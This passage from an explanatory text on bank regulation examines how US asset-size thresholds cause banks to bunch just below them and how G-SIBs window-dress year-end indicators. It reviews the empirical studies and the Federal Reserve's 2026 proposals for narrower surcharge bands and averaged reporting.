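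Under a rule adopted in September 2026, the Fed will publish its stress test models and scenarios each year for public comment and average the results of the two latest tests when setting a bank's capital buffer. This openness helps banks plan, but it also makes the test easier to prepare for. Regulators are also working on liquidity rules that would give banks credit for assets pledged to borrow from the Fed in an emergency. SVB had not tested that kind of borrowing in 2022 and couldn't arrange enough of it during the run.

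Supervision has changed more than the rules have. According to Once, Bowman has moved to cut the Fed's supervision division by about 30%, and examination teams must now report monthly on any matter where they were unsure whether to act. The reports address the reluctance that Starling described, though a smaller staff will have to do the work. Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, reports that the Fed is also reorganising supervision into five regions, each under one leader.

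Appel (2026) argues in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed* that the Fed's own board made SVB's failure possible. The Fed plans to raise its asset thresholds and adjust them for inflation and economic growth, so that banks must be larger before stricter standards apply. If the $100 billion threshold rises, a bank growing as fast as SVB did would enter Category IV even later.

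## How a jump in burden changes bank behaviour

SVB grew past $100 billion in 2020 without slowing down. Many other banks stop just short of a threshold, or wait below it until they can cross by a wide margin. This causes bunching, where there are more banks just below the threshold than the normal spread of sizes would produce. Economists measure bunching partly to estimate what rules cost, since banks have a reason to exaggerate the cost when a regulator asks.

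### The sizes a bank should avoid

Suppose a bank with assets of T or more must meet extra duties that cost C a year, and every dollar of assets earns r a year before that cost. A bank with assets of x, somewhat above T, earns rx − C. If it shrinks to just below T, it earns almost rT. Shrinking pays whenever

rT > rx − C, which is the same as x < T + C/r.

No bank gains by exceeding the line by less than C/r, the added annual cost divided by the return on assets. If the cost is $1 million and the return is 1%, that gap is $100 million. With the line at $10 billion, a bank with $10.05 billion earns $500,000 a year on the assets above the line but pays $1 million for having them, so it should shrink. A bank with $10.2 billion earns $2 million on its assets above the line and should stay where it is. The gap is wider for less profitable banks, reaching $200 million at a return of 0.5%.

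Unlike the warehouse owner who put a wall through his building, a bank can't get under a Dodd-Frank Act threshold by dividing its assets between two subsidiaries. The thresholds count the assets of the whole banking group.

### Why a small cost can open a wide gap

The formula holds only if every dollar of assets is equally profitable, in which case a bank would never stop growing. In practice a bank has to pay more to attract more money, so each additional dollar earns less. The bank stops growing when the next dollar would add nothing to its profit, so giving up the last few hundred million dollars of assets costs it very little.

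Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, built this into a model of US banks. They treat the cost of crossing a line as a fixed share of the bank's profit. Let S be the size a bank would choose if there were no line. By shrinking from S to T, it loses this share of its profit:

share lost = 1 − (T/S) × (1 + ln(S/T)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The first bracket reflects the smaller number of dollars the bank has left. The second reflects the higher profit on each of them, because a smaller bank can pay less for its funding. The bank shrinks if the share lost is smaller than the cost of crossing.

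In the 2022 working-paper version, the three economists put the cost of the $10 billion threshold at 0.41% of annual profit, and average profit at 1.6% of assets. The table applies those figures to three invented banks.

| Size without the line | Annual profit | Profit lost by shrinking to $10 billion | Cost of crossing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10.5 billion | $168 million | $0.19 million | $0.68 million | Shrink |
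| $11 billion | $176 million | $0.75 million | $0.71 million | Cross, narrowly |
| $12 billion | $192 million | $2.83 million | $0.78 million | Cross |

The break-even size is about $10.97 billion, so the threshold discourages banks from choosing sizes within a range almost $1 billion wide. For the same cost, the simple formula C/r, with the average return of 1.6%, would give a gap of about $40 million. The actual gap is wider because the share of profit a bank loses by shrinking is roughly half the square of the proportional cut in its assets. A bank that cuts its assets by 1% loses about 0.005% of its profit, and one that cuts them by 10% loses about 0.5%.

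### Counting banks on either side of $10 billion

If bank sizes were spread evenly between $9 billion and $11 billion, half the banks in that range would be below $10 billion. Donald Morgan and Bryan Yang used this benchmark in *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics. They recorded each bank's size every quarter for roughly five years before and after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The law put banks above $10 billion under a new regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose manual for examiners is 924 pages long. It also required these banks to run annual stress tests and capped their debit-card fees, which roughly halved the average fee.

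The share of observations between $9 billion and $11 billion that were below the $10 billion line rose from 48% before the law to 77% after it. Morgan and Yang found no such shift between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion. They also counted how often a bank with $9 billion to $10 billion spent the next four quarters above the line. This happened in 25 of 167 cases before the law (15%) and in 16 of 217 cases after it (7%).

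Small banks are more common than large ones, so some excess below any line is normal. Hou and Warusawitharana (2018), in *Effects of fixed nominal thresholds for enhanced supervision*, therefore calculated the ratio of banks within 20% below a line to banks within 20% above it. At $10 billion, the average ratio rose from 1.2 in 2003–2006 to 3.3 in 2015–2017. At $25 billion, where no major rule began, it was 1.4 in both periods. Alvero and colleagues found no sign of avoidance in similar checks at $20 billion and $40 billion and on data from before 2010, so a general preference for round numbers doesn't explain the pattern.

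The average number of banks between $8 billion and $10 billion rose from 10.5 to 22.6, while the number between $10 billion and $12 billion fell only from 8.8 to 8.1. So most of the banks bunched below the $10 billion threshold had probably grown towards it and paused, rather than shrunk back from above it.

### Waiting, then jumping

The model implies that a growing bank would pause at the line. Suppose the size a bank would choose without the line grows by 7.7% a year, the average growth rate of banks in Alvero and colleagues' sample before the Dodd-Frank Act. The bank would stay at $10 billion for about 15 months, until that size passed $10.97 billion, and then cross. Under the simple formula, with its $100 million gap, it would wait less than two months.

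A merger lets a bank cross the threshold without spending time in the unprofitable range. Crossing costs about the same whether a bank ends up slightly or far above the threshold, so a bank that is going to cross does better to add a lot of assets at once. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, found that banks approaching the $10 billion threshold slowed their growth, mainly by taking in deposits more slowly, and then sped up by buying other banks.

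While they waited, banks added fewer securities and earned a lower return on their assets. When they did make acquisitions, they chose larger and riskier targets than before. These acquisitions should worry a regulator more than the waiting, because the rule encouraged banks to grow sharply just as they entered stricter supervision.

Few banks seem to stay below the $10 billion threshold for good. Ballew and colleagues report that of 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. This seems inconsistent with Hou and Warusawitharana, who found an average of 22.6 banks between $8 billion and $10 billion in 2015–2017. Either most of those banks had only recently reached $8 billion or the two samples differ, so three is probably not a reliable estimate of how many banks were waiting below the threshold.

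Researchers also disagree about whether waiting banks lend less. In *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) used an event study, which measures how share prices react to news, and concluded that investors expected higher net costs for banks above the lines. They also found that banks just below the lines increased their assets and loans more slowly and charged higher rates on commercial loans. Ballew and colleagues point out that the evidence on loan rates came from syndicated loans, which several banks make together and which mostly involve very large lenders. In their own data, waiting banks limited their securities holdings, but their loan rates and small business lending did not change noticeably.

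Banks may also put off crossing a threshold because they expect the rules to change. Some of the costs of crossing are one-off, such as building a stress-testing system, and a bank wastes that money if lawmakers raise the threshold a year later. The Fed's plan to raise its asset thresholds gives any bank with slightly less than $100 billion a reason to hold back now. Bunching in such a period therefore partly reflects the rule changes banks expect.

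### Costs that banks report and costs that their behaviour reveals

US regulators have to weigh the costs of their rules against the benefits, and they often depend on banks for the cost figures. Alvero and colleagues wanted an estimate that banks couldn't inflate. They reasoned that, without regulation, the number of banks would fall smoothly as size increases, and they calculated how large a cost would explain the observed cluster of banks just below each threshold. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the Dodd-Frank rules that began at $10 billion and $50 billion together cost 0.52% of annual profit, or $4.16 million, enough to pay 52 compliance officers $80,000 each. Only 0.11 percentage points of that, or slightly under $1 million, came from the $50 billion threshold.

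Banks' own figures are much higher. A survey of ten banks by the magazine *Bank Director* implied a cost of 9.9% of annual profit. The American Action Forum, a policy group, estimated 1.8%, and figures for JPMorgan and Citigroup came to 0.9%. Alvero and colleagues conclude that the surveys are consistent with banks exaggerating to win lighter rules.

Exaggeration probably explains part of the gap, but the two kinds of figure also measure different things. The bunching estimate covers only the rules that begin at the two lines, not those that apply to every bank. It is also net of any savings, such as cheaper funding due to disclosure, which a bank answering a survey has no reason to subtract. JPMorgan and Citigroup also face G-SIB rules that don't apply to a bank with $50 billion in assets.

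The estimate also depends heavily on how little profit a bank gives up by shrinking. If every dollar between $10 billion and $10.97 billion earned the average 1.6%, a bank that avoided that range would give up about $15.6 million a year. The cost it was escaping would then be close to 10% of profit, matching the highest survey figure. That is implausible for a bank that has already reached the size it wants. But a bank that is still catching up with demand, perhaps because it can't raise capital fast enough, may earn a good return on its next loans, so its decision to stay below $10 billion would imply a higher cost than the model gives. Alvero and colleagues tested whether their assumption about funding costs distorts the result near $10 billion. They found an error of about 0.04 percentage points on an estimate of 0.41, but they still assumed that banks were at their preferred size.

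Banks' accounts are an even less reliable guide to the cost. The same economists compared spending on items such as legal advice, data processing and auditing at banks above and below $10 billion in assets, before and after 2010. None of these expenses rose significantly at the larger banks. But accounts don't record the cost of holding extra capital as an expense, and the banks with the most to lose from the rules may have avoided them by staying small.

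The bunching method can also produce large estimates. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, applied it to US disclosure and governance rules for listed companies and estimated a total compliance cost of 4.1% of market value for a median company. This makes it less likely that the low estimate for banks is just a result of the method.

### What happened when the lines moved

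Changes to the rules provide a good test, because bunching should rise and fall with the cost of complying. In 2018 Congress dropped the stress tests for banks slightly above $10 billion but kept the cap on debit fees. Alvero and colleagues' estimate of the regulatory cost at that threshold roughly halved, from 0.41% to 0.22% of profit. At $50 billion, the estimate fell from 0.11% to almost zero. Only six quarters of data followed the change, so the size of the drop is uncertain. *Rolling Back Dodd-Frank* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) reports that the easing probably made small banks more willing to grow past $10 billion, and that bank shareholders welcomed it.

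Estimates for the $50 billion threshold were uncertain even before 2018. Morgan and Yang found too few banks near it to draw any conclusion. Hou and Warusawitharana found that the ratio of banks below it to banks above it rose from 1.6 to 2.4, but the later period averaged only 3.4 banks in the lower band and 1.8 in the upper one, so a single bank moving across could have changed the ratio a great deal. The standard error on Alvero and colleagues' estimate of 0.11% implies a plausible range of about 0.02% to 0.20%.

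In the Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, Siedlarek and Wang (2026) used quarterly data on bank sizes from 2016 to 2023 to compare bunching before and after the 2019 tailoring rule took effect in 2020.

| Line | Change in the rules | Bunching just below | Banks crossing upwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | Removed | Fell | Rate roughly doubled |
| $100 billion | New entry point to Category IV | Appeared, clearly | 4 before, 5 after |
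| $250 billion | Boundary between Categories IV and III | Increased, more weakly | 2 before, 4 after |

When crossing $50 billion brought extra duties, about three-quarters of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below that line. That share fell once the extra duties no longer applied there. Between $80 billion and $120 billion, banks were fairly evenly spread before 2020, but afterwards many more were at around $90 billion.

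Siedlarek and Wang suggest that bunching is weaker at $250 billion because crossing that line mostly tightens duties that a Category IV bank already has. One new duty in Category III is an extra capital buffer that regulators can switch on in a boom, but it has cost banks little because US regulators have never used it. This explanation fits the simple model, in which the gap above a line grows with the cost that begins there.

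The result at $50 billion is the most convincing of the three, since bunching and crossings both changed in the expected direction. The evidence at $100 billion is weaker than it looks on the chart. Each observation is one bank in one quarter, so a bank that stayed at $90 billion throughout 2020–2023 would count 16 times. A bank could also have been that size for reasons unrelated to the rule. But a bank trying to stay below $100 billion might well leave a margin in case customers suddenly deposit more, which would put the bunching at about $90 billion.

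The crossings don't prove that the new thresholds are harmless. Pandemic relief payments swelled deposits in 2020 and 2021, and inflation then raised the dollar size of every bank. Either could have pushed banks over a threshold they would otherwise have avoided. Siedlarek and Wang say the numbers at $100 billion and $250 billion are too small for firm conclusions, and they left out the $700 billion threshold because only six banks were anywhere near it.

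### Do small businesses pay for the line?

If crossing a regulatory threshold makes lending more expensive, borrowers may pay part of the cost. Dhasmana (2026), in *Regulatory Thresholds and the Supply of Small Business Credit*, studied loans that the US Small Business Administration partly guarantees. Banks choose which side of the $10 billion threshold to be on, so simply comparing interest rates at banks just above and just below it could be misleading. Dhasmana therefore measured the jump in rates at the threshold in 2006–2009 and again in 2012–2019, and took the difference.

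Interest rates on loans above the line rose by 0.5 to 0.86 percentage points relative to those below it, depending on the version of the test. This is a substantial increase, since the average loan's rate was 2.83 points above the prime rate, banks' benchmark for their best customers. On a $90,000 loan, about the typical size in the data, the borrower would pay about $450 to $770 more in the first year. Loans above the line also tended to be smaller and shorter, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

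There are two reasons to treat this result as provisional. Dhasmana repeated the test at thresholds of $6 billion, $7 billion and $8 billion, where no such rule begins, and got estimates of 0.77 to 1 point. These were not statistically significant, but they were about as large as the estimate at the real threshold, so something else may have been raising rates at larger banks in those years. Dhasmana also writes that the effect is mainly at banks that do a lot of business lending, but the study's table shows the larger effect at banks that do little.

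Bunching also complicates the comparison. One version of the test leaves out banks within about 5% of the line, roughly $9.5 billion to $10.5 billion, to remove those that had adjusted their size. But Alvero and colleagues estimate that avoidance extends to almost $11 billion. The remaining banks just above the line may therefore be unusual, such as recent buyers of other banks, and their rates could be higher for that reason.

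### A burden worth avoiding can still be worth imposing

Bunching is evidence that a rule imposes a cost on banks, but a legislator also needs to know what the rule achieves. In the warehouse example, the owner of South wanted to get it below 100 tonnes even though 100 tonnes was the right place for the duty to begin. Alvero and colleagues intend their figures to be compared with an estimate of the benefits, such as a lower chance of a financial crisis.

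The amount of bunching also depends on how easily firms can adjust. A bank can sell securities or turn away deposits within weeks, so even a minor cost may produce visible bunching. A threshold that banks can't easily avoid might impose a far larger cost and produce almost none.

Some regulators even want banks to hold back from growing. Jeremy Stein, a former Fed governor, suggested that regulation should discourage large size, and compared capital requirements that rise with size to a progressive tax. Morgan and Yang extend the idea to other rules based on size, and ask whether banks' fear of a threshold is a flaw or a benefit. Hou and Warusawitharana note that the total assets of banks above $250 billion fell sharply relative to the economy between 2009 and 2017. They think this may have made the financial system safer, though they don't claim that the rules caused the fall.

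This defence is much weaker at $10 billion, because nobody considers banks of that size systemically important. Discouraging their growth may even help the largest banks a little. Alvero and colleagues simulated the industry with and without the Dodd-Frank costs. With the costs, banks between $10 billion and $50 billion shrank to avoid the rules, fewer new banks entered, and the market share of banks above $50 billion rose slightly, although those banks faced the strictest rules.

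## How banks lower the measured indicator without lowering the risk

A bank that stays under $10 billion by growing more slowly is smaller than it would have been, but banks can also lower the measured indicator while leaving the risk unchanged or moving it elsewhere. They can do this in four ways: shrinking the indicator around the measurement date, restructuring the firm, relabelling an activity, or moving the activity to a less regulated firm.

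### Four kinds of arbitrage

Window-dressing is arbitrage by timing. A bank runs down the measured positions shortly before the reporting date and builds them up again afterwards. The accusation is old. Newspaper columnists made it against American banks after the Civil War, as Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021) recall in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*

When a rule applies only to a certain type of legal entity, a bank can avoid it by restructuring. Deutsche Bank ran most of its American business through a company called Taunus, which also owned a smaller American bank and therefore counted as a bank holding company. The Dodd-Frank Act was about to make such companies meet US capital requirements on their own. In 2012 Deutsche Bank moved the American bank to another part of the group, so Taunus stopped being a bank holding company but kept its much larger securities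 business. The Federal Reserve closed this loophole in 2014 by requiring large foreign banks to put their US subsidiaries under one holding company.

Relabelling was common before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks moved mortgage securities and other assets into "conduits", shell companies that paid for them by selling short-term debt. The bank promised to step in if the conduit couldn't repay its investors. US regulators treated a promise to cover credit losses much like a loan, but required at most a tenth as much capital for a promise to provide cash (a "liquidity guarantee"). On $10 billion of assets, that meant at most $80 million instead of $800 million. Banks wrote most of their guarantees as liquidity guarantees, on terms that covered nearly all credit losses too. Viral Acharya, Philipp Schnabl and Gustavo Suarez showed in 2013 that when the market froze, the banks bore most of the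 losses and outside investors bore very few.

An activity can also move to firms under lighter rules. In 2013 US regulators told banks to be more careful about lending to companies already deep in debt. Economists at the New York Fed later found that the most closely supervised banks cut this lending, while nonbank lenders expanded theirs and borrowed more from banks. Some of the risk therefore returned to the banks indirectly.

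G-SIB surcharges seem to have moved some lending in the same way. Favara, Ivanov and Rezende (2023) found that the surcharges reduced corporate lending by G-SIBs, but that borrowers largely made up the difference at other banks. This may not count as arbitrage. The surcharge is meant to discourage the largest banks from becoming more important, so regulators may have wanted lending to move to smaller banks.

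Window-dressing is easier to study than the other three because it leaves a trace. The number falls in December and recovers in January.

### Why a reading on one day invites it

Most indicators in a G-SIB's score measure the bank's position on the last day of its financial year. Garcia and colleagues calculate that these indicators make up almost 87% of the total. The resulting surcharge lasts for at least a year. In the United States, a decrease in the surcharge also takes effect a year sooner than an increase.

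Suppose an invented European bank, Harbour, expects a score of 235. It has €800 billion of risk-weighted assets and holds 6% of all the privately negotiated derivatives in the sample of large banks. Derivatives count for one-fifteenth of the score, so they contribute

10,000 × 6% × 1/15 = 40 points.

If Harbour cuts these derivatives by a fifth for the last days of December, their contribution falls to about 32 points and its score to about 227, below the boundary of 230 between the first and second bands. Harbour's surcharge therefore drops from 1.5% to 1%, which lowers its capital requirement by €4 billion.

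Because scores are relative, Harbour's score also depends on what its competitors do. If every other bank cut its derivatives by a fifth and Harbour did nothing, Harbour's share would rise to 7.4% and its score to about 244. If every bank, including Harbour, cut by a fifth, no score would change. Even a bank that would rather not window-dress therefore has a reason to do so if it expects its competitors to.

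A difference between countries supports the idea that the single reading date causes this behaviour. The leverage ratio is another rule that affects how much banks want to hold at the end of a quarter. EU banks could calculate it from their position on the last day, while some other countries required a daily average. *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) reviews a study by Aldasoro, Ehlers and Eren, which found that EU banks withdrew from short-term lending markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks elsewhere.

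### Which positions shrink easily

Derivatives are the most convenient way to lower the indicator, because regulators count their notional amount. In an interest-rate swap, for example, two parties exchange fixed for floating interest on a sum that never changes hands, called the notional amount. If a bank pays a fixed rate on €1 billion under one swap and receives the same rate on €900 million under another, it can replace both with a single swap on €100 million. Its exposure to interest rates stays the same, but the notional amount falls from €1.9 billion to €100 million.

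Banks can reduce the notional amount of their derivatives by cancelling contracts that offset each other, which is called compression. Specialist companies do this for many banks at once, using an algorithm to find the offsetting contracts. *How Do Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Capital Surcharges?* (Berry, Khan and Rezende, 2021) cites an estimate that compression could eliminate about three-quarters of the notional amount in one sample of EU contracts.

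When a bank uses compression to cancel redundant contracts for good, its accounts become simpler, and the old figure arguably overstated the bank's importance. Compression becomes window-dressing when the bank times it for December and lets the notional amount build up again in the new year.

Repos, which come next, are short loans secured by securities. They are often overnight, so a bank can let them lapse on 31 December and enter new ones in January. The table draws on Berry and colleagues and on the Federal Reserve's 2026 proposal, which sorts the indicators partly by how easily a bank can manage them.

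| Position | Can a bank lower it for one day? |
|---|---|
| Privately negotiated derivatives | Yes, by compression |
| Lending to and borrowing from financial firms | Yes, largely by letting repos lapse |
| Securities held for trading or sale | Yes, since most are easy to sell and buy back |
| Hard-to-value assets | Hardly, since they have few buyers |
| Securities issued | Hardly, since much of the figure is the bank's own market value |
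| Payments and underwriting | No, since the figure covers the whole year |

### What the European and American studies measured

In *Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?*, Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2018) asked whether euro-area banks lower their scores at year-end. In a later version of the study, they estimated that year-end scores fell by about 3 points at banks that report data for the G-SIB exercise, and by another 8 points at G-SIBs. The falls were mainly in size and cross-border activity.

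Garcia and colleagues used about twice as many banks, 166 from across the EU, with data from late 2014 to early 2020. Official scores exist only for year-end, so they estimated the other quarters from similar items in the banks' regulatory reports. At year-end, all banks' scores fell by about 5 points, those of banks that report for the exercise fell by another 4, and those of G-SIBs fell by a further 12. Some G-SIBs lost more than 70 points, which is most of the width of a band.

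They then counted 13 banks that would have been in a higher band in the neighbouring quarters. Three of these avoided the G-SIB list altogether, and together the 13 saved more than €31 billion of capital. Six banks dipped into a lower band every year from 2015 to 2019. But the count of 13 depends on the assumptions. It falls to nine if estimated scores are compared with other estimated scores rather than official ones, and to five if non-EU banks also shrank sharply in December.

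Some G-SIBs also face a national surcharge at least as high as their G-SIB surcharge, and only the higher of the two applies. These banks had nothing to gain from a lower G-SIB score, and they behaved no differently at year-end from other reporting banks. This makes innocent explanations for the other G-SIBs' year-end behaviour less likely.

Berry and colleagues compared the eight US G-SIBs with 19 other large banks. In the fourth quarter, the G-SIBs' scores under method 2, which sets their surcharges in practice, fell by 4% to 5% relative to the other banks' scores. A 4.4% drop would take a bank from 550 points to below 530, lowering its surcharge by half a percentage point.

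The only statistically significant fall was in the G-SIBs' privately negotiated derivatives, which dropped by about 12%. Indicators that US rules measure as averages did not fall, and neither did those that affect only whether a bank is a G-SIB, which was never in doubt for these eight banks. An earlier version, *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?* (Berry, Khan and Rezende, 2020), used data on interest-rate contracts going back to 1996. In those data, the G-SIBs' year-end drop in swaps and forwards grew relative to other banks after the surcharge began in 2016.

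### The Basel Committee's test

All these studies compare G-SIBs mainly with other banks, and the two groups differ in many ways besides the surcharge. G-SIBs trade more and have different customers, and other rules introduced at about the same time may have affected them more.

A bank slightly below a threshold can lose a lot by crossing it, while a bank in the middle of a band gains little from moving a few points either way. Naylor and colleagues therefore compared banks by their distance from a threshold, in a working paper published by the Basel Committee. Their data covered 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to 2022, and 97% of the world's privately negotiated derivatives.

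They put 15 banks in the "just below" group, because these were usually within 40 points below a threshold. The other 55 were the comparison group, which included 13 banks that had been G-SIBs. A difference-in-differences design asks whether the gap between two groups changes when a rule arrives. For each bank and year, the three economists calculated

[(Q3 − Q4) + (Q1 − Q4)] / [½ × (Q3 + Q1)],

where Q3, Q4 and Q1 are the bank's derivatives at the end of the third and fourth quarters and of the following first quarter.

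Before 2016 this measure averaged about 5% in both groups. It then stayed near that level in the comparison group but rose above 20% in the "just below" group in 2019. After adjusting for size, business model, capital and country, the gap between the groups widened by 8 percentage points. The 15 banks held €351 trillion of derivatives, so 8% of that is roughly €30 trillion, about half of the year-end fall across all 70 banks.

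Their printed formula doubles a temporary fall, so holdings that go from 100 to 90 and back to 100 give 20% instead of 10%. The conclusion still holds, because the measures in their robustness checks that don't double the fall give a gap of 6 to 8 points, or roughly 3% to 4% of global activity. In a shorter account of the work, Naylor, Corrias and Welz put the effect at 3% to 5%.

The choice of the 40-point range matters more. Narrowing it to 30 points below a threshold raises the estimate to 12 points. Counting banks up to 25 points on either side cuts it to 4, which is not statistically significant, and a range from 20 points below to 15 above gives zero. The economists suggest that banks just above a threshold don't try to get below it because they expect supervisors to move them back up if they do. That is plausible, but the economists chose the range after seeing the pattern in the data.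 The gap was also no longer significant in 2020 and 2021, when fewer of the 15 banks were close to a threshold.

### The banks' reply

In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed replacing year-end figures with averages. The derivatives industry's association and two other groups replied in their *Joint Response to BCBS G-SIB Window Dressing Consultation* (ISDA, 2024) that the Committee's concern about window-dressing lacked a robust basis. One of those groups, the Institute of International Finance (IIF, 2024), called the possibility of window-dressing the score "remote", because scores are relative and single indicators correlate only weakly with the total. This is a fair point about a bank in the middle of a band, but Harbour is five points above a line and needs to move only one indicator to drop below it.

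The Financial Services Forum, which represents the eight US G-SIBs, plotted the change in each bank's score from the third to the fourth quarter between 2018 and 2023, for its members and for the other large US banks that report the data. Scores rose at some banks and fell at others in both groups, and the Forum saw no "smoking gun". It suggested tax planning, year-end accounting and contract renewals as other reasons for a fall.

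The Forum used the same regulatory filings and nearly the same comparison group as Berry and colleagues. They disagree mainly about what to measure. A cut in one indicator can be invisible in the total score. If derivatives make up 12% of a bank's score, and the bank cuts them by 12% in December while everything else grows by 2%, its score still rises by 0.3%, and the Forum's chart doesn't show the cut. The Forum also didn't separate banks near a threshold from the rest, or check whether the falls reversed in January.

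Its point about other causes is stronger, but it applies mainly to studies that compare G-SIBs with smaller banks. Tax planning could well affect G-SIBs more than smaller banks, but it is hard to see why it would affect banks 20 points below a threshold more than banks 50 points below, or why that difference would start in 2016. Naylor and colleagues also allow for other causes, attributing only about half of the fall to the G-SIB rules.

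Pliszka and Schlam of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, tested the claim again in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, using eight years of data on large international banks. They found that G-SIBs cut their exposures at year-end, and rebuilt them afterwards, about twice as strongly as other banks did. The rebound is evidence against a lasting change in their business. But this result again compares G-SIBs with other banks, so it doesn't settle the objection about the comparison group. The paper's finding that the effect was larger at G-SIBs close to moving into a different surcharge is stronger evidence against that objection.

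Migueis and Peirce (2025), in a Federal Reserve study, reached a more sceptical conclusion. They found "limited evidence" that G-SIBs manage their activities to avoid higher surcharges, though some activities, such as holdings of securities for trading or sale, grew more slowly near a threshold. They were testing whether the surcharge had made G-SIBs less risky, so they looked at growth, which might not reflect a cut that a bank reverses in January. The two results are compatible, and together they are discouraging, because banks may have responded more on the measurement date than in the rest of the year.

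The studies still differ on whether banks shrink only derivatives or much else besides, largely because they use different data and cover banks under different local rules. US G-SIBs have less reason to cut their total size in late December, because the US indicator for size is an average over the quarter. All these studies use quarter-end figures, when banks have other reasons to look small, so they probably understate how far positions fall from their usual level.

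### Who pays for it

Window-dressing moves part of the burden onto other banks. Retail banks find it harder to window-dress because they hold fewer positions that they can run down in a few days. When banks that trade heavily shrink in December, the retail banks' shares of the total rise, and the international method overstates the retail banks' importance.

Customers and other lenders can lose access to funding. Investment funds and securities dealers use repos to borrow cash overnight, and they need it on reporting dates such as 31 December too. Garcia and colleagues cite several studies in which large European banks pulled back from this market around reporting dates, leaving it thinner. In one of them, Munyan estimated that non-US banks withdrew an average of $170 billion from the US repo market at quarter-ends, with effects on bond markets and money market funds. If a financial shock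 hit on one of those days, fewer lenders would be there to absorb it.

It is less clear how much of this is due to the G-SIB rules. Naylor and colleagues found only a marginally significant effect for repos, and they treat it with caution. Banks may also cut repos at year-end because of the leverage ratio or the several national levies that use year-end figures. The best evidence comes from a study of daily transactions by Bassi, Behn, Grill and Waibel. In the last four days of the year, G-SIBs close to a threshold cut the repos that count towards their score but kept the others, while G-SIBs further away cut neither. But the study covered only six G-SIBs, three in each group.

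The evidence against the G-SIB rules is therefore strongest for derivatives, where compression does customers little harm because it leaves each party's market risk almost unchanged. Repo withdrawals do more damage, but many of them might continue even if regulators changed the G-SIB score, because other rules also depend on a bank's position at the end of a quarter or year.

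## Ways to soften thresholds and keep them current

Legislators can reduce cliffs and window-dressing without giving up thresholds. There are several ways to do this, and the Federal Reserve included most of them in its March 2026 proposal on the G-SIB surcharge, which mainly changes method 2, the American score with fixed coefficients. Six of the eight US G-SIBs face a higher surcharge under the American rules than under Basel's, and Walker (2026) reports in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* that the difference has never been larger.

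None of this is in force yet. The Fed's board voted six to one to publish the proposal, according to National Mortgage News, and public comment closed in June. On 1 December 2026 Bowman told Congress that the Fed expected to finish the rule shortly but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

### Narrower bands

Under method 2, a bank's surcharge now rises by half a percentage point for every 100 points of score. The Fed would cut the bands to 20 points and the steps to 0.1 percentage points. Any G-SIB with a score of up to 189 would pay the minimum of 1%, and above that

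surcharge = 1% + 0.1% × (score − 189) / 20,

with the fraction rounded up to the next whole number. The table applies both schedules to a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets.

| Score | Surcharge today | Extra capital today | Proposed surcharge | Proposed extra capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 230 | 1.5% | $15 billion | 1.3% | $13 billion |
| 275 | 1.5% | $15 billion | 1.5% | $15 billion |
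| 329 | 1.5% | $15 billion | 1.7% | $17 billion |
| 330 | 2.0% | $20 billion | 1.8% | $18 billion |
| 375 | 2.0% | $20 billion | 2.0% | $20 billion |

A bank whose score rises from 329 to 330 must now add $5 billion in capital, but would have to add only $1 billion under the proposal. A 100-point increase would still require $5 billion. Requirements would stay the same for banks in the middle of an old band, rise for those near the top, and fall for those near the bottom. The Fed has observed that scores tend to cluster near the top of a band, especially at year-end, so the change would raise requirements for the banks that have benefited most from the old bands.

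Narrower bands don't remove the incentive to window-dress, however. Suppose a bank can lower its score by 8 points for the last days of December. With 100-point bands, this helps only if the score is less than 8 points above a line, which is true of 8 scores in every 100, and it saves the bank $5 billion. With 20-point bands, it helps at 8 scores in every 20 and saves $1 billion. The average gain is $400 million in both cases, but the proposal would give many banks a mild incentive instead of giving a few a very strong one.

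The largest cliff would also remain. A bank becomes a G-SIB at 130 points under the international method, and its surcharge then jumps from zero to at least 1%, or $10 billion for a bank of this size. The Fed would keep the international bands unchanged to stay consistent with other countries.

Narrow bands suit capital requirements, which can rise in small steps. Duties such as employing a safety team can't be divided this way, so the legislator can only stagger them across different thresholds.

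### Averages in place of a single date

The Fed would measure most indicators as averages over the year instead of on 31 December. If a bank holds $100 billion of some position for 355 days and $80 billion for the last ten, its year-end figure is 20% too low, but its daily average is only about 0.5% too low. To lower the average by 20%, the bank would have to hold 20% less all year, which is a real reduction.

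Averaging costs money, so the Fed would require daily figures only for positions a bank can change quickly, such as derivatives, securities held for trading or sale, and lending to other financial firms. G-SIBs already track most of these daily for other rules. Monthly figures would be enough for foreign claims, where a bank may have to trace guarantors and collateral by hand, and for hard-to-value assets, which a bank can't easily sell for just a day.

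The weak point is the 130-point threshold for becoming a G-SIB. Large banks below it would report as they do now, with scores based on the average of four quarter-end figures. The Fed reasons that these banks have less incentive to manage their numbers, which is true of most of them. But a bank with a score of 128 has more to lose from two extra points than any existing G-SIB, and to stay below the threshold it would need to shrink on only four known dates a year.

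Averages also lag behind a growing bank's size. If a bank grows 10% a year, its annual average is almost 5% below its year-end size. This lag hardly matters when growth is slow, but it helped delay SVB's entry into Category IV.

The same trade-off applies to the Fed's stress tests. Its board voted six to one to average the results over two years (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). If a bank's projected losses go from 2% of its risk-weighted assets one year to 4% the next, the average is 3%. Averaging spares the bank a sudden jump in required capital caused by an odd scenario, but if its risk really has doubled, it delays half the increase in capital by a year.

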